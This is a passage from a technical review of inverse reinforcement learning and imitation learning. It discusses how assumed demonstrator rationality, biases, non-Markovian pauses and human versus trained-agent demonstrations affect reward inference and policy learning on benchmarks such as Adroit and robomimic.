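A wrong beta does less harm when the demonstrator's errors are Boltzmann noise. In an imitation test by Bajgar and colleagues, a slight underestimate of beta gave better results than an overestimate. They ran the test with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, their method did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. With more demonstrations, the assumed beta explained more of the variation in the results.

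Beta sets how much weight the learner gives each observed choice, which probably explains why a low value helps when data are scarce. Suppose one road is better than another by one unit, and the learner starts with even odds on which it is. A single choice moves the odds that the chosen road is better to 2.7 to 1 at a beta of 1, and to 148 to 1 at a beta of 5. A learner that assumes the higher value will therefore treat one mistaken choice as near proof of a preference, and a small dataset has few other choices to correct the error.

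Assuming a low beta does not protect against systematic bias. In the near-goal and far-goal example, the far goal's true reward is 2, but lowering the assumed beta from 5 to 2 would reduce the reward inferred from the short-sighted demonstrator from 0.75 to 0.12. If the learner assumes the demonstrator is less reliable, it has to infer a lower reward for the far goal to explain why the demonstrator avoids it so consistently.

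*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers beta only for choices that are probably biased. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people choose between pairs of answers from a language model instead of demonstrating a task. A second language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a bias, and the learner gives less weight to choices that are more likely to be biased. When simulated biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one, the trained model picked the unbiased answer more often than a model trained without the correction. A biased choice between two answers is probably easier to spot than the biased steps in a long demonstration.

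### Learning the bias from behaviour

If assuming the wrong bias is so harmful, a learner might try to infer the bias instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. They used an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones, plus a noisy Boltzmann version of each. Of the biased demonstrators, one was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome and one underestimated it. The other two discounted hyperbolically. The "naive" one gave in to small rewards on its way, while the "sophisticated" one foresaw the temptation and took a longer route around it.

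Their learner modeled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. In one version, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards of 1,000 other grids until it reproduced the policies there. In the other version, which had no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased demonstrations.

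Shah and colleagues measured return by planning optimally with the inferred reward and counting the true reward collected, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the version with some known rewards earned 89.5% and the version without them 86.4%. The same network earned 79.7% under an assumption of Boltzmann noise and 67.0% under an assumption of optimality.

They were nevertheless pessimistic, because a neural network plans only approximately. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%, and they thought learning the bias could not make up for that gap. But an optimal demonstrator suits the exact planner. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, since it fell to 8.7% on the unbiased demonstrator with Boltzmann noise.

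When the demonstrators were biased but not noisy, the exact planner still earned between 87.5% and 98.9%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chan and colleagues, whose experiment measured something different. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square and stays there. Identifying that square is enough to earn a nearly perfect return, even if the learner has the other rewards wrong.

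Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, deal with mistakes that people repeat. Their example is a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A four days running. A Boltzmann model that knows her reward treats every trip as a fresh choice, so it still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead:

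P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)), where J(π) is the expected return of policy π.

The person draws one policy and keeps to it, so her past choices help predict her later ones. In a simplified example, a habit of taking route B is initially 20 times as likely as a habit of taking route A, and people follow their habit nine days in ten. Each trip by route A then multiplies the odds of an A habit by nine, so four such trips move the odds from 20 to 1 against to about 328 to 1 in favour.

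Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It predicted real players' actions much better than the usual Boltzmann model did. It was about as accurate as behavioural cloning trained on far more human data, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. The test covered only prediction, since the model was given the reward. They hope that inverting the model would also improve reward inference. This is plausible, because four trips made out of one habit are weaker evidence of a preference for route A than four independent decisions.

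*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) also holds the reward fixed and infers what a driver pays attention to. The simulated driver picks a subset of the objects on the road and plans as though the others did not exist. It tends to pick objects that matter for the plan, but it has a bias towards or against each type of object, such as ice, traffic cones or parked cars. From 125 trips per driver, the method recovered the biases about ice and cones well. It did worse on parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers usually attend to them whatever their bias.

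Banerjee and colleagues then gave standard IRL 100 trips by a driver that tended to ignore ice. The learner was given the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discount factor it assumed for the driver. Its best-fitting policy was still more erratic than the driver and sometimes missed the destination. The policy mostly used one of two ice patches, while the driver used both about equally. The researchers chose this road layout to show that the failure is possible, and they allowed only simple bonuses, so the experiment does not show how often IRL would fail or whether a richer reward would fit.

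### Reward and error explain the same behaviour

Learning a bias and a reward together faces a general obstacle. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward and a planner that turns rewards into a policy. The learner sees only the policy, which is compatible with any reward because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

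Some of these pairs are absurd but fit the behavior perfectly. A commuter may want nothing and drive to work by reflex, she may get a point for each action she happens to take and plan one step ahead, or she may want to arrive as late as possible and always choose the worst way to do it. Watching her in new cities would not rule these out, because a pair can specify what she does everywhere. The resulting loss could also be large, since for any policy a learner adopts on her behalf, some possible reward makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

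Preferring the simplest explanation does little to separate sensible accounts of a person from absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's policy, and the absurd pairs need only a few more instructions. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

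They argue less formally that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot get these from observation.

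The informal step can be challenged. If the shortest program for human behaviour really works by planning towards a reward, then the absurd pairs are longer, because they have to be extracted from that program. Simplicity would then favour the sensible pair, but only by a few instructions over its own reversal, and more data would not increase that lead. This reply also assumes that people have something like a single reward, which is doubtful. Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since physicists face a similar problem in separating laws of nature from initial conditions, and simplicity seems to work well enough for them.

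The practical reply is to accept the result and add assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that it is close to optimal or that the learner knows its reward in some tasks. Their experiments show how much work the near-optimality assumption does. These are their results for the naive hyperbolic discounter, where the last column tests predictions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls:

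| Learner | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network that first imitates an optimal planner | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Network without that first step | 2.6% | 71.1% |
| Exact planner | 96.1% | 24.9% |

The network without the assumption predicted the demonstrator best but learned almost nothing useful about its reward. The exact planner predicted the demonstrator less accurately but learned much more about the reward. Choosing the learner that imitated best would therefore have been a mistake, even if imitation had been tested in new environments. Learning the reward depended on an assumption that did not come from the data.

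### Who chooses the error

In all the tests with simulated demonstrators, the experimenter chose the error and usually simplified it to suit the learner. Most of the demonstrators in Chan and colleagues' experiments have a single bias at a constant strength. Shah and colleagues' demonstrators plan in the same way on thousands of grids, although the researchers think that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Banerjee and colleagues' simulated drivers decide at the start of a trip what to look at and never look again, and the method that infers their biases assumes that they behave this way.

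A good score therefore shows that a learner can handle the simulated error. Chan and colleagues came closer to testing an unforeseen error when they swapped the two kinds of myopia, but the learner still modelled the demonstrator as myopic. None of these simulations shows how much of a real driver's reward a learner would recover, because a real driver may plan carefully at one junction, overlook ice at the next, and take the third turning out of habit.

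## A simulated hand opening doors and hammering nails

Replacing a trained agent with a human demonstrator shows what difference the person makes only if the rest of the experiment stays the same. Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated five-fingered robot hand, comes close to allowing this comparison on two tasks that have recordings from both a trained agent and a human operator. In one, the hand unlatches a door and pulls it open, and in the other, it picks up a hammer and drives a nail into a board.

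In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents, some on these recordings, to find which settings make adversarial imitation work. Several of the best settings changed when the demonstrations came from a person. They scored every policy by its return on the benchmark's own reward and did not measure reward recovery.

### The recordings

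The demonstrations come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. For each task, it holds 25 human demonstrations and 5,000 by an agent that already solves the task, according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations from each source and kept only every 20th step, as earlier studies had done to make imitation harder. This reduces a 200-step demonstration to ten state-action pairs, and a dataset of 11 demonstrations to roughly 110.

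The study covered ten combinations of task and demonstrator. Four come from the door and hammer tasks, which each have demonstrations from both trained agents and people. The other six use only trained agents. Five of these are walking and running tasks from OpenAI Gym, and in the sixth the hand turns a pen to a target angle. The study didn't use human demonstrations for the pen because the human data consist of a single very long recording.

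### The search for good settings

Adversarial imitation involves many design choices, such as the size of the networks, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward for the policy. Orsini and colleagues wrote one program with more than 50 of these choices as options. They first drew 12,083 random combinations of settings and trained an agent with each combination on each of the ten tasks. After removing the options that clearly did badly, they drew another 25,334 combinations. Most of their conclusions are based on the roughly 253,000 agents trained in this second round.

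The researchers varied all the settings at once because the settings interact. For example, some versions of the discriminator worked well only when their learning rate (the size of the training steps) was 100 to 300 times smaller than the agent's. Someone who changed only one setting and held the others fixed could easily have blamed the wrong one.

Each agent played 50 episodes at ten points during its training, and its score is the average return over all of them, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that ends up equally good but learns slowly. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. To compare two reward formulas, for example, the researchers took all the combinations that used each formula and reported the 95th percentile of their scores, which one combination in twenty exceeds. A user who tries 13 random combinations has about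 an even chance of finding one that good.

The user would have to recognise it, though, and that normally requires the true reward, which people use imitation to avoid writing down. Hussenot's doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning* (2022), which includes the study, treats choosing settings without the reward as a separate problem.

### What counts as a score of 1

A score of 1 means that a policy matched the return of the demonstrator it learned from. On the door task, the trained agent's return was 2,882 and the person's was 796. On the hammer task, their returns were 12,794 and 3,071. A policy that scores 1 after learning from the person would therefore score only about 0.29 on the trained agent's scale for the door and 0.26 for the hammer.

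This makes the two sources look more alike than they are. On the door task, the 95th percentile averaged over training was 0.57 with trained-agent demonstrations and 0.56 with human ones, but those scores correspond to returns of about 1,620 and 420. The next table converts scores at the end of training back into returns in the same way.

| Task and demonstrator | Demonstrator's return | 95th percentile, as a score | 95th percentile, as a return | Best combination, as a return |
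|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, trained agent | 2,882 | 0.91 | 2,620 | 3,350 |
| Door, person | 796 | 0.83 | 650 | 3,120 |
| Hammer, trained agent | 12,794 | 1.26 | 16,200 | 18,700 |
| Hammer, person | 3,071 | 1.15 | 3,600 | 18,300 |

Surprisingly, the best policies that learned from a person earned nearly as much as the best that learned from the trained agent (last column). They earned 3.9 times the person's own return on the door task and 6.0 times on the hammer task. Good results were much rarer with human data, however. On the door task, nine in ten combinations finished below 0.25 of the person's score when trained on human data, and below 0.72 of the agent's score when trained on the agent's data.

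These policies earned a return several times higher than the person's, so they cannot have matched the person's behaviour exactly. Orsini and colleagues note that the door's reward is highest when the door is fully open and that the person might stop slightly before that. A policy that has no way to stop may keep collecting the reward. The scores don't show whether the extra return came from this or from better technique. Either way, a high score on the human tasks is poor evidence of faithful imitation.

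### The choices that reversed

Let D be the probability that the discriminator gives to a state-action pair having come from the demonstrator. The study tried several ways of turning D into a reward for the policy, and two of them matter here:

AIRL formula: r = ln D − ln(1 − D)

Original formula: r = −ln(1 − D)

The first is the reward that Fu, Luo and Levine used in AIRL, and the second comes from Ho and Ermon. Here "AIRL" means only the first reward formula. AIRL's special form of discriminator was a separate option in the program. One part of that form had little effect on the return, and the other part lowered the return.

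With trained-agent demonstrations the AIRL formula did best. With human demonstrations the original formula did better. Three other preferences changed as well:

| Setting | Trained-agent demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| Input to the discriminator | States and actions, on most tasks | States without actions |
| Size of the discriminator | Little effect unless very small | Smaller clearly better |
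| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation among the best | PUGAIL |

A regulariser keeps a network from fitting its data too closely. Spectral normalisation limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs. PUGAIL trains the discriminator to treat the policy's behaviour as a mixture of good and bad, whereas the usual method treats all of it as bad. Regularisation in general helped more with human demonstrations, as did lower learning rates for the discriminator.

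These last results are consistent with each other, because a large discriminator with only about 110 examples can memorise them and then label everything the policy does as wrong, leaving the policy with no signal about how to improve. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the quirks of human demonstrations are easier to overfit than those of a trained policy. That seems likely, because a trained agent presumably varies less from one run to the next.

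The choices of reward formula and input made a moderate difference on the door and hammer tasks. Orsini and colleagues plotted both comparisons on an axis from 0.5 to 0.8 in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, so neither choice changed the score by more than about 0.3. Across all ten tasks, how the program rescaled its observations often mattered much more than the reward formula.

The study's best overall values for these settings are the AIRL formula, a discriminator that receives states and actions, and spectral normalisation. Eight of the ten tasks behind those values used demonstrations from trained agents. Because of the reversal, someone who adopted the values for human data would get the less suitable option for all three settings.

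### A demonstrator who pauses

Orsini and colleagues' main example of how people differ from trained agents is a demonstrator who stops to think. Suppose the demonstrator moves the simulated hand up to the door handle, holds still for 19 steps and grasps the handle on the 20th. Of the actions recorded at that position, 95% are holding still and 5% are grasping, so a policy that always takes the most common action will never open the door.

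Drawing actions at random in those proportions is better but still wrong. Such a policy would grasp within the first five steps 23% of the time and would still be waiting after 40 steps 13% of the time. The woman's behaviour is non-Markovian as well as multimodal. She grasped the handle when she had finished thinking, and a policy that depends only on the current position does not account for how long the hand has waited.

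Keeping only every 20th step makes this worse. The step on which she starts to move has a one in twenty chance of being kept, so if she pauses once in each of the 11 demonstrations, there is a 57% chance that none of the kept steps shows her starting to move.

The pause is even more damaging for reward inference. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with a beta of 1 would treat the demonstrator's thinking time as a preference and infer that holding still is worth ln 19, or about 2.9 units, more than grasping the handle.

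The example is plausible, but the study does not report how often the operator paused. The recordings contain what a policy would observe but not the full simulator state, which makes them hard to replay and watch.

### Two ways to measure a mismatch

Orsini and colleagues explain why the better formula changed by comparing what each formula makes the policy minimise. With a perfect discriminator, the AIRL formula minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's and the demonstrator's distributions of states, with the sum weighted by the policy's distribution. The original formula minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

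Suppose a person opens the door in 160 steps and stops recording. The policy copies her perfectly, but its episodes always last 200 steps, so it spends the last 40 in a situation she never recorded. If we call everything she did state A and everything afterwards state B, she spends all her time in A, while the policy spends 80% of its time in A and 20% in B.

KL(policy, person) = 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0) = ∞

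The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of them with their average, M, which has 90% in A and 10% in B:

JS = ½ · KL(policy, M) + ½ · KL(person, M) = ½ · 0.044 + ½ · 0.105 = 0.075

It can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however different the two distributions are. (The study's formula omits the factors of one half, but the limit of ln 2 that it gives belongs to the version with them.)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric, so it would still be 0.075 if the person spent 20% of her time in B and the policy never went there. The KL divergence would fall from infinity to ln(1 / 0.8), or 0.22. It stays finite when the policy leaves out part of what the person did, but is infinite when the policy does anything she never did.

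The policy's rewards at each step differ in the same way. In the example, a perfect discriminator outputs a D of 0.56 in state A and 0 in state B. The original formula then gives a reward of 0.81 in A and 0 in B. The AIRL formula gives 0.22 in A and minus infinity in B. No real discriminator is perfect, but if one output a D of 0.001 in B, the reward there would still be −6.9 under the AIRL formula, compared with 0.001 under the original.

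A policy can avoid that penalty by never finishing. Suppose the person spent a fifth of her 160 steps pausing at the handle. A policy that went to the handle and stayed there would have a KL divergence of about ln 5, or 1.6, ignoring the few steps needed to get there. The policy that opens the door has an infinite divergence, so the AIRL formula, taken literally, ranks staying at the handle above opening the door with time left over. The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks them the other way round, at 0.42 for the policy that stays at the handle and 0.075 for the one that opens the door.

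Orsini and colleagues suspect that the bounded penalty is what helps with human data, because the policy may be unable to match the person exactly. The arithmetic supports this explanation, though the trouble in the example comes from the 40 leftover steps, and multimodal behaviour alone would not obviously hurt the AIRL formula. A policy that learned only one of two routes round a lake would receive a modest, finite penalty for leaving out the other.

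### People, or the way they were recorded

The study concludes that trained-agent demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, but its two human datasets differ from the trained-agent datasets in several ways that are mostly unrelated to how people choose.

The human operator decided when a demonstration was over, so some recordings are longer than the 200 steps for which the agent always had to act. If a person took 300 steps, the policy has to make the same movement one and a half times as fast, which takes it through similar positions with different commands. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why showing the discriminator the actions did harm, since it could always use them to recognize the policy. A slow trained agent recorded under the same rules might cause the same reversal.

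Some of the human recordings may show failures. Orsini and colleagues suspected this of the hammer data because some returns were low, and later work supports them. *MoDem* (2022) allowed 200 steps for the door and 250 for the hammer, and relaxed the success criterion for both tasks because fewer than five of the human demonstrations met the strict one in that time. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) deliberately used a low-scoring sample of human data, recorded with virtual-reality equipment. Returns on the hammer task ranged from −260, barely above the −274 or so that a random policy earns, to 9,570.

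The comparison between people and programs therefore also reflects differences in skill. Separating the two effects would require recordings from operators of known and varying skill.

The operator was also not trying to earn the benchmark's reward. Someone who opens a door most of the way and stops has done what she intended, but the scoring counts the missing reward as a shortfall. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless consider the benchmark's reward a reasonable measure of policy quality. That measure is certainly imperfect. In experiments with the same tasks and human demonstrations, *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) found that two standard agents earned a higher final return on the door task than its own method but did not succeed more often.

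*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) reports that several methods earned high returns on the door and hammer tasks with unrealistic actions that exploit bugs in the simulator. It is unknown whether any of the high-scoring policies in the 2021 study did the same, but returns several times the demonstrator's raise the possibility.

Finally, only two tasks had demonstrations from both trained agents and people. The about 51,000 agents that learned from people in the second round all used the same 22 demonstrations. Training more agents makes the ranking of settings more precise for those 22, but it cannot show whether another operator's recordings would produce the same ranking. Orsini and colleagues say that two environments are too few for general conclusions.

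Several of these explanations could have been tested with trained-agent data, but Orsini and colleagues report no such test. An experimenter could cut the agent's demonstrations short when the door opens, insert pauses, or mix in failed runs, and check whether the original formula starts to outperform the AIRL formula.

The study's conclusion can be defended on the grounds that anyone who collects human demonstrations will meet most of these conditions. People decide when they are done, work at their own speed, and sometimes fail. Someone choosing a method for human data therefore has little need to know whether a ranking reversed because of how the operator made decisions or how the demonstrations were recorded. The distinction matters a good deal for inverse reinforcement learning, though, because a learner needs a model of how people choose, and the study gives little evidence about that.

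### Later results on the same tasks

In 2021 Orsini and colleagues believed they were the first to solve the door and hammer tasks by imitating the human demonstrations. Later methods succeed much more often, but most of the improvement comes from methods that also receive the task's reward. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) compares ten agents on the same 25 human demonstrations per task, using nine tenths for training. It reports the success rate separately from how closely each agent's movements follow human ones.

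The likeness score in the next table comes from dynamic time warping, which lines up two movements that run at different speeds before comparing them. A higher score means the movement is more human-like. RLPD and IQL are reinforcement-learning algorithms that also train on recorded demonstrations. MAQ and HiMAQ restrict the agent to short sequences of actions learned from the human data. HiMAQ, the new method, represents those sequences at two levels of detail.

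| Method | Receives the task's reward | Success, door | Success, hammer | Likeness, door | Likeness, hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | 2% | 0% | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| RLPD | Yes | 96% | 100% | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| MAQ with IQL | Yes | 93% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| HiMAQ with IQL | Yes | 95% | 87% | 0.87 | 0.68 |

RLPD drives the nail in every time but moves nothing like a person, while MAQ with IQL moves fairly like a person but never drives the nail in. Success and human-like movement are thus nearly independent on this task, so readers can't infer one from a study that reports only the other. The 2021 study reports only return, which is closer to a measure of success.

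Luqman and colleagues also showed 22 people pairs of video clips, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and asked which was human. When the agent combined HiMAQ and RLPD, they chose its clip 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. The agent clips came from the best five of each agent's 25 runs, so a typical run is probably easier to distinguish from a human demonstration.

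Behavioural cloning is the only method in the 2026 comparison without access to the reward, and it almost always fails on these two tasks. The best adversarial imitators of 2021 seem to have done far better from only 11 demonstrations, although their results are measured as return and their settings were chosen using the true reward. The 2026 comparison includes no adversarial method, so we cannot tell from it whether the preference for the original formula would still hold today.

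*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) found that adversarial imitation methods struggled on the Adroit hand tasks, even with demonstrations from a trained agent, unless they were carefully regularised and tuned. Starting two related imitation methods from a cloned policy helped little, because they quickly unlearned it while their reward was still random. The paper's proposed method avoids this by deriving a reward from the cloned policy, and it matched or beat cloning, also on trained-agent data.

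Trained agents are still a common source of demonstrations for the simulated hand. *Going with the Flow* (2026) generates its Adroit demonstrations from existing expert policies and keeps only the successful runs, so the demonstrations contain neither failures nor human timing.

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes a method called DARP and takes the demonstrations for its main simulated tasks from a reinforcement-learning policy that it describes as optimal. It then repeats the comparison with behavioural cloning using human demonstrations of one block-stacking task for a simulated robot arm. DARP again did better, succeeding 60% of the time against 45% for behavioural cloning.

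## Robot-arm demonstrations from trained agents and from human operators

The door and hammer recordings came from people of unknown skill. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, recorded human operators whose different skill levels were known as they steered a simulated robot arm. They also recorded a trained agent doing two of the same tasks, and released the data and code as robomimic.

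The study compared six methods, none of which infers a reward. Three imitate the demonstrator. The other three use offline reinforcement learning, which receives the task's reward (here 1 for success and 0 otherwise) and tries to improve on the recorded behaviour without further practice. Every score is the learned policy's success rate, so the study doesn't measure how accurately a reward could be recovered.

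The study still matters for IRL because it tests whether a ranking of methods obtained with a trained agent also holds for people, as most IRL experiments assume. An IRL method that has only recordings would also have to run offline reinforcement learning on the reward it inferred. If offline learning fails on human data even with the correct reward, inferring the reward more accurately will not fix the problem.

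### Three sources of data

The tasks get steadily harder. The arm picks up a cube in Lift, moves a drinks can from one bin to another in Can, and fits a square nut over a rod in Square. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them.

Mandlekar and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the Lift and Can tasks and saved a copy every 600,000 steps, which gave 5 copies for Lift and 13 for Can. They recorded 300 episodes from each copy. Most copies never succeeded, while the last few succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The agent could not learn the harder tasks even after a lot of tuning, so only people demonstrated those.

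One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each single-arm task. Six operators gave another 50 each, or 300 in total; two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. They steered the arm with their smartphones while watching a video stream, some from thousands of miles away. On Can, the operator who gave 200 demonstrations took 116 steps on average, about six seconds, while the inexperienced pair took 304. That operator's 200 demonstrations contain about 23,000 steps, compared with 585,000 in the agent's data.

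### A ranking that reverses

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) did best of the offline methods on the agent's data. It estimates Q values from the recordings, generates several actions that resemble the recorded ones, and takes the one with the highest value. The table compares it with behavioural cloning and a version of cloning that takes recent steps into account.

| Task and demonstrator | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
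|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, trained agent | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% |
| Can, trained agent | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| Can, one operator | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Can, six operators | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% |
| Square, one operator | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Square, six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% |

On Can, BCQ performs best of the three methods with the agent's data and worst with both sets of human data. On Lift, all three reached 100% with human data, so they can't be ranked on that task. The order also reverses between agent and human data when the policies see camera images instead of exact object positions, but BCQ then leads plain cloning by only about five points on the agent's Can data.

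Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning in general does well on agents' data and badly on people's, but their evidence comes mostly from one method, BCQ. A second, conservative Q-learning, scored only 1.3% on the agent's Can data, and a third, IRIS, did much better on the human Can data than on the agent's.

They traced BCQ's poor results to its Q values. When they gave the part of BCQ that proposes actions the same settings as cloning, the only remaining difference was that cloning drew an action at random, while BCQ took the one with the highest Q value. On the experienced operator's Can data, cloning succeeded 95.3% of the time and BCQ 32.0%.

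BCQ may have done worse than cloning because the operators finished the task, so their recordings contained no bad actions to learn from. To check this, one operator demonstrated Can twice from each of 100 starting positions, once properly and once tossing the can out of reach. BCQ still succeeded less often than cloning (44.7% versus 64.0%), so adding examples of failure was not enough to close the gap. The amount of data may matter more, but the study does not report a test with the agent's recordings cut down to the size of the human ones.

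The researchers also tuned each method separately for each source of data. This is fair to the methods, but it means that their settings changed along with the demonstrator. Cloning, for instance, could represent five alternative actions when it learned from people and only one when it learned from the agent. Settings chosen for one source can also transfer badly to another. BCQ did best on the agent's data with an extra network that adjusts each proposed action towards a higher Q value, but switching that network on for the experienced operator's Can data cut success from 88.7% to 8.0%.

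These figures are for the best version of each policy, which the researchers found by running 50 test episodes at regular points in training. Without a simulator, they would probably have to keep the version that best predicts the demonstrator's next action in held-out data. In a separate check on the experienced operator's Square data, that version succeeded 2.7% of the time and the best one 80.7%, so prediction accuracy was a very poor guide to whether the policy could do the task.

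### Good and bad demonstrators of both kinds

For cloning, the human operators were easier to learn from than the agent. On Can, it reached 95.3% with one operator, 86.0% with six, and 64.7% with the agent. The agent's data consist largely of failures, and cloning imitates good and bad behaviour alike, so 64.7% is surprisingly high. The failing copies of the agent probably seldom lifted the can, so most of the recorded actions near the target bin would have come from the copies that could do the task.

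BCQ could use the reward to identify which episodes were worth copying, so the agent's data posed the problem it was designed to solve. The reversal therefore appeared in a comparison between an agent recorded at every stage of its training and people who could already do the task. It is weak evidence about how people differ from a fully trained agent, the demonstrator in most IRL experiments.

Skill made a large difference among the people too. These are the results on Square, with 100 demonstrations from each pair of operators:

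| Operators | Average steps | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced pair | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Adequate pair | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| Inexperienced pair | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs together | 271 | 46.7% | 73.3% | 15.3% |

Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered the score of cloning by 12 points but raised that of cloning with memory by 7, so whether clumsy demonstrations help depends on the learner. Cloning with memory scored higher still, 84.0%, when it trained on 200 demonstrations from the single experienced operator.

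A reward learner that used one beta for all six operators would treat a beginner's fumble as being as deliberate as an expert's grasp. To avoid this, some IRL methods estimate each demonstrator's skill.

### What half a second of memory adds

Suppose the open gripper is just above the nut. The operator may be lowering it for a first attempt or raising it after a failed one, so its current position doesn't determine her next move. Her behaviour is non-Markovian, at least as far as the learner can observe it, and a policy given only the current position has to mix the two movements in its predictions. A few earlier positions are enough to tell them apart.

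Cloning with memory uses a recurrent neural network, which predicts the next action using a summary of earlier steps. The network clears this summary every ten steps, or half a second, which is too short to measure how long an operator pauses to think, as in the example of the hand at the door handle. Training on 30 or 50 steps at a time made no significant difference, so the useful information must come from the very recent past.

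Speed alone does not seem to explain the benefit, since the researchers could not reproduce it by supplying speed directly. When they added the gripper's velocity to the recurrent network's observations, success on the experienced operator's Square data fell from 84.0% to 42.7%. They suspect that the network overfitted to the extra information.

Memory can also help a policy by indicating which demonstrator's behaviour it is continuing. Each of the 13 saved copies of the agent acts on the current state alone, but their pooled demonstrations are not Markovian, because the last few steps help identify which copy is acting and so predict what it will do next. The same applies to six operators with different habits. On Square, memory added about 5 points with one operator and 25 with six.

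Pooling cannot be the whole explanation. On the Transport task, where two experienced operators each worked one arm, adding memory raised the success rate from 17.3% to 71.3%. Part of that gain may come from other differences between the recurrent network and the plain one.

### The average of two good routes

An obstacle stands straight ahead. Half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees to the left of it and half steer 30 degrees to the right. The simplest form of cloning predicts one steering angle, a, and training minimises the average squared error:

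½(a − 30)² + ½(a + 30)² = a² + 900

The error is smallest at a = 0, which is straight into the obstacle. It is 900 there and 1,800 at either safe angle. More data would not help, because the policy has found the correct average. If three quarters of the demonstrators went right, the policy would steer 15 degrees to the right and might still clip the edge.

For human data, Mandlekar and colleagues avoided this by having the network output a mixture of up to five alternative actions, with a probability for each. They then removed the mixture from cloning with memory. With experienced operators, success rates fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 82.0% on Square and from 71.3% to 69.3% on Transport. With six operators, they fell from 78.0% to 58.0% on Square and from 65.3% to 27.3% on Transport. This suggests that the conflicting actions arose mainly between people, each of whom was fairly consistent.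 However, Transport barely changed with six operators when the policy worked from camera images.

Newer policies, based on diffusion or flow, start from random noise and refine it over several steps into an action, so different noise can lead to different actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared such policies with plain regression, which predicts a single action. On four synthetic navigation tasks with several valid routes, regression averaged the routes into an invalid one and never succeeded. It also scored 0% with a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in either of two ways.

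A policy can succeed without learning every route, however. One of the methods that Datres and colleagues tried on the tissue task learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time. That is fine for someone who only wants the tissue grasped, but the policy captures only half of the demonstrator's behavior.

They also estimated how many distinct ways of acting the recordings contain in a typical state. The estimate was about 2.3 for the tissue task when they looked 30 steps ahead, and between 1.0 and 1.25 for five standard simulation benchmarks, where regression remained competitive. Researchers had used some of these benchmarks to showcase policies that represent several ways of acting.

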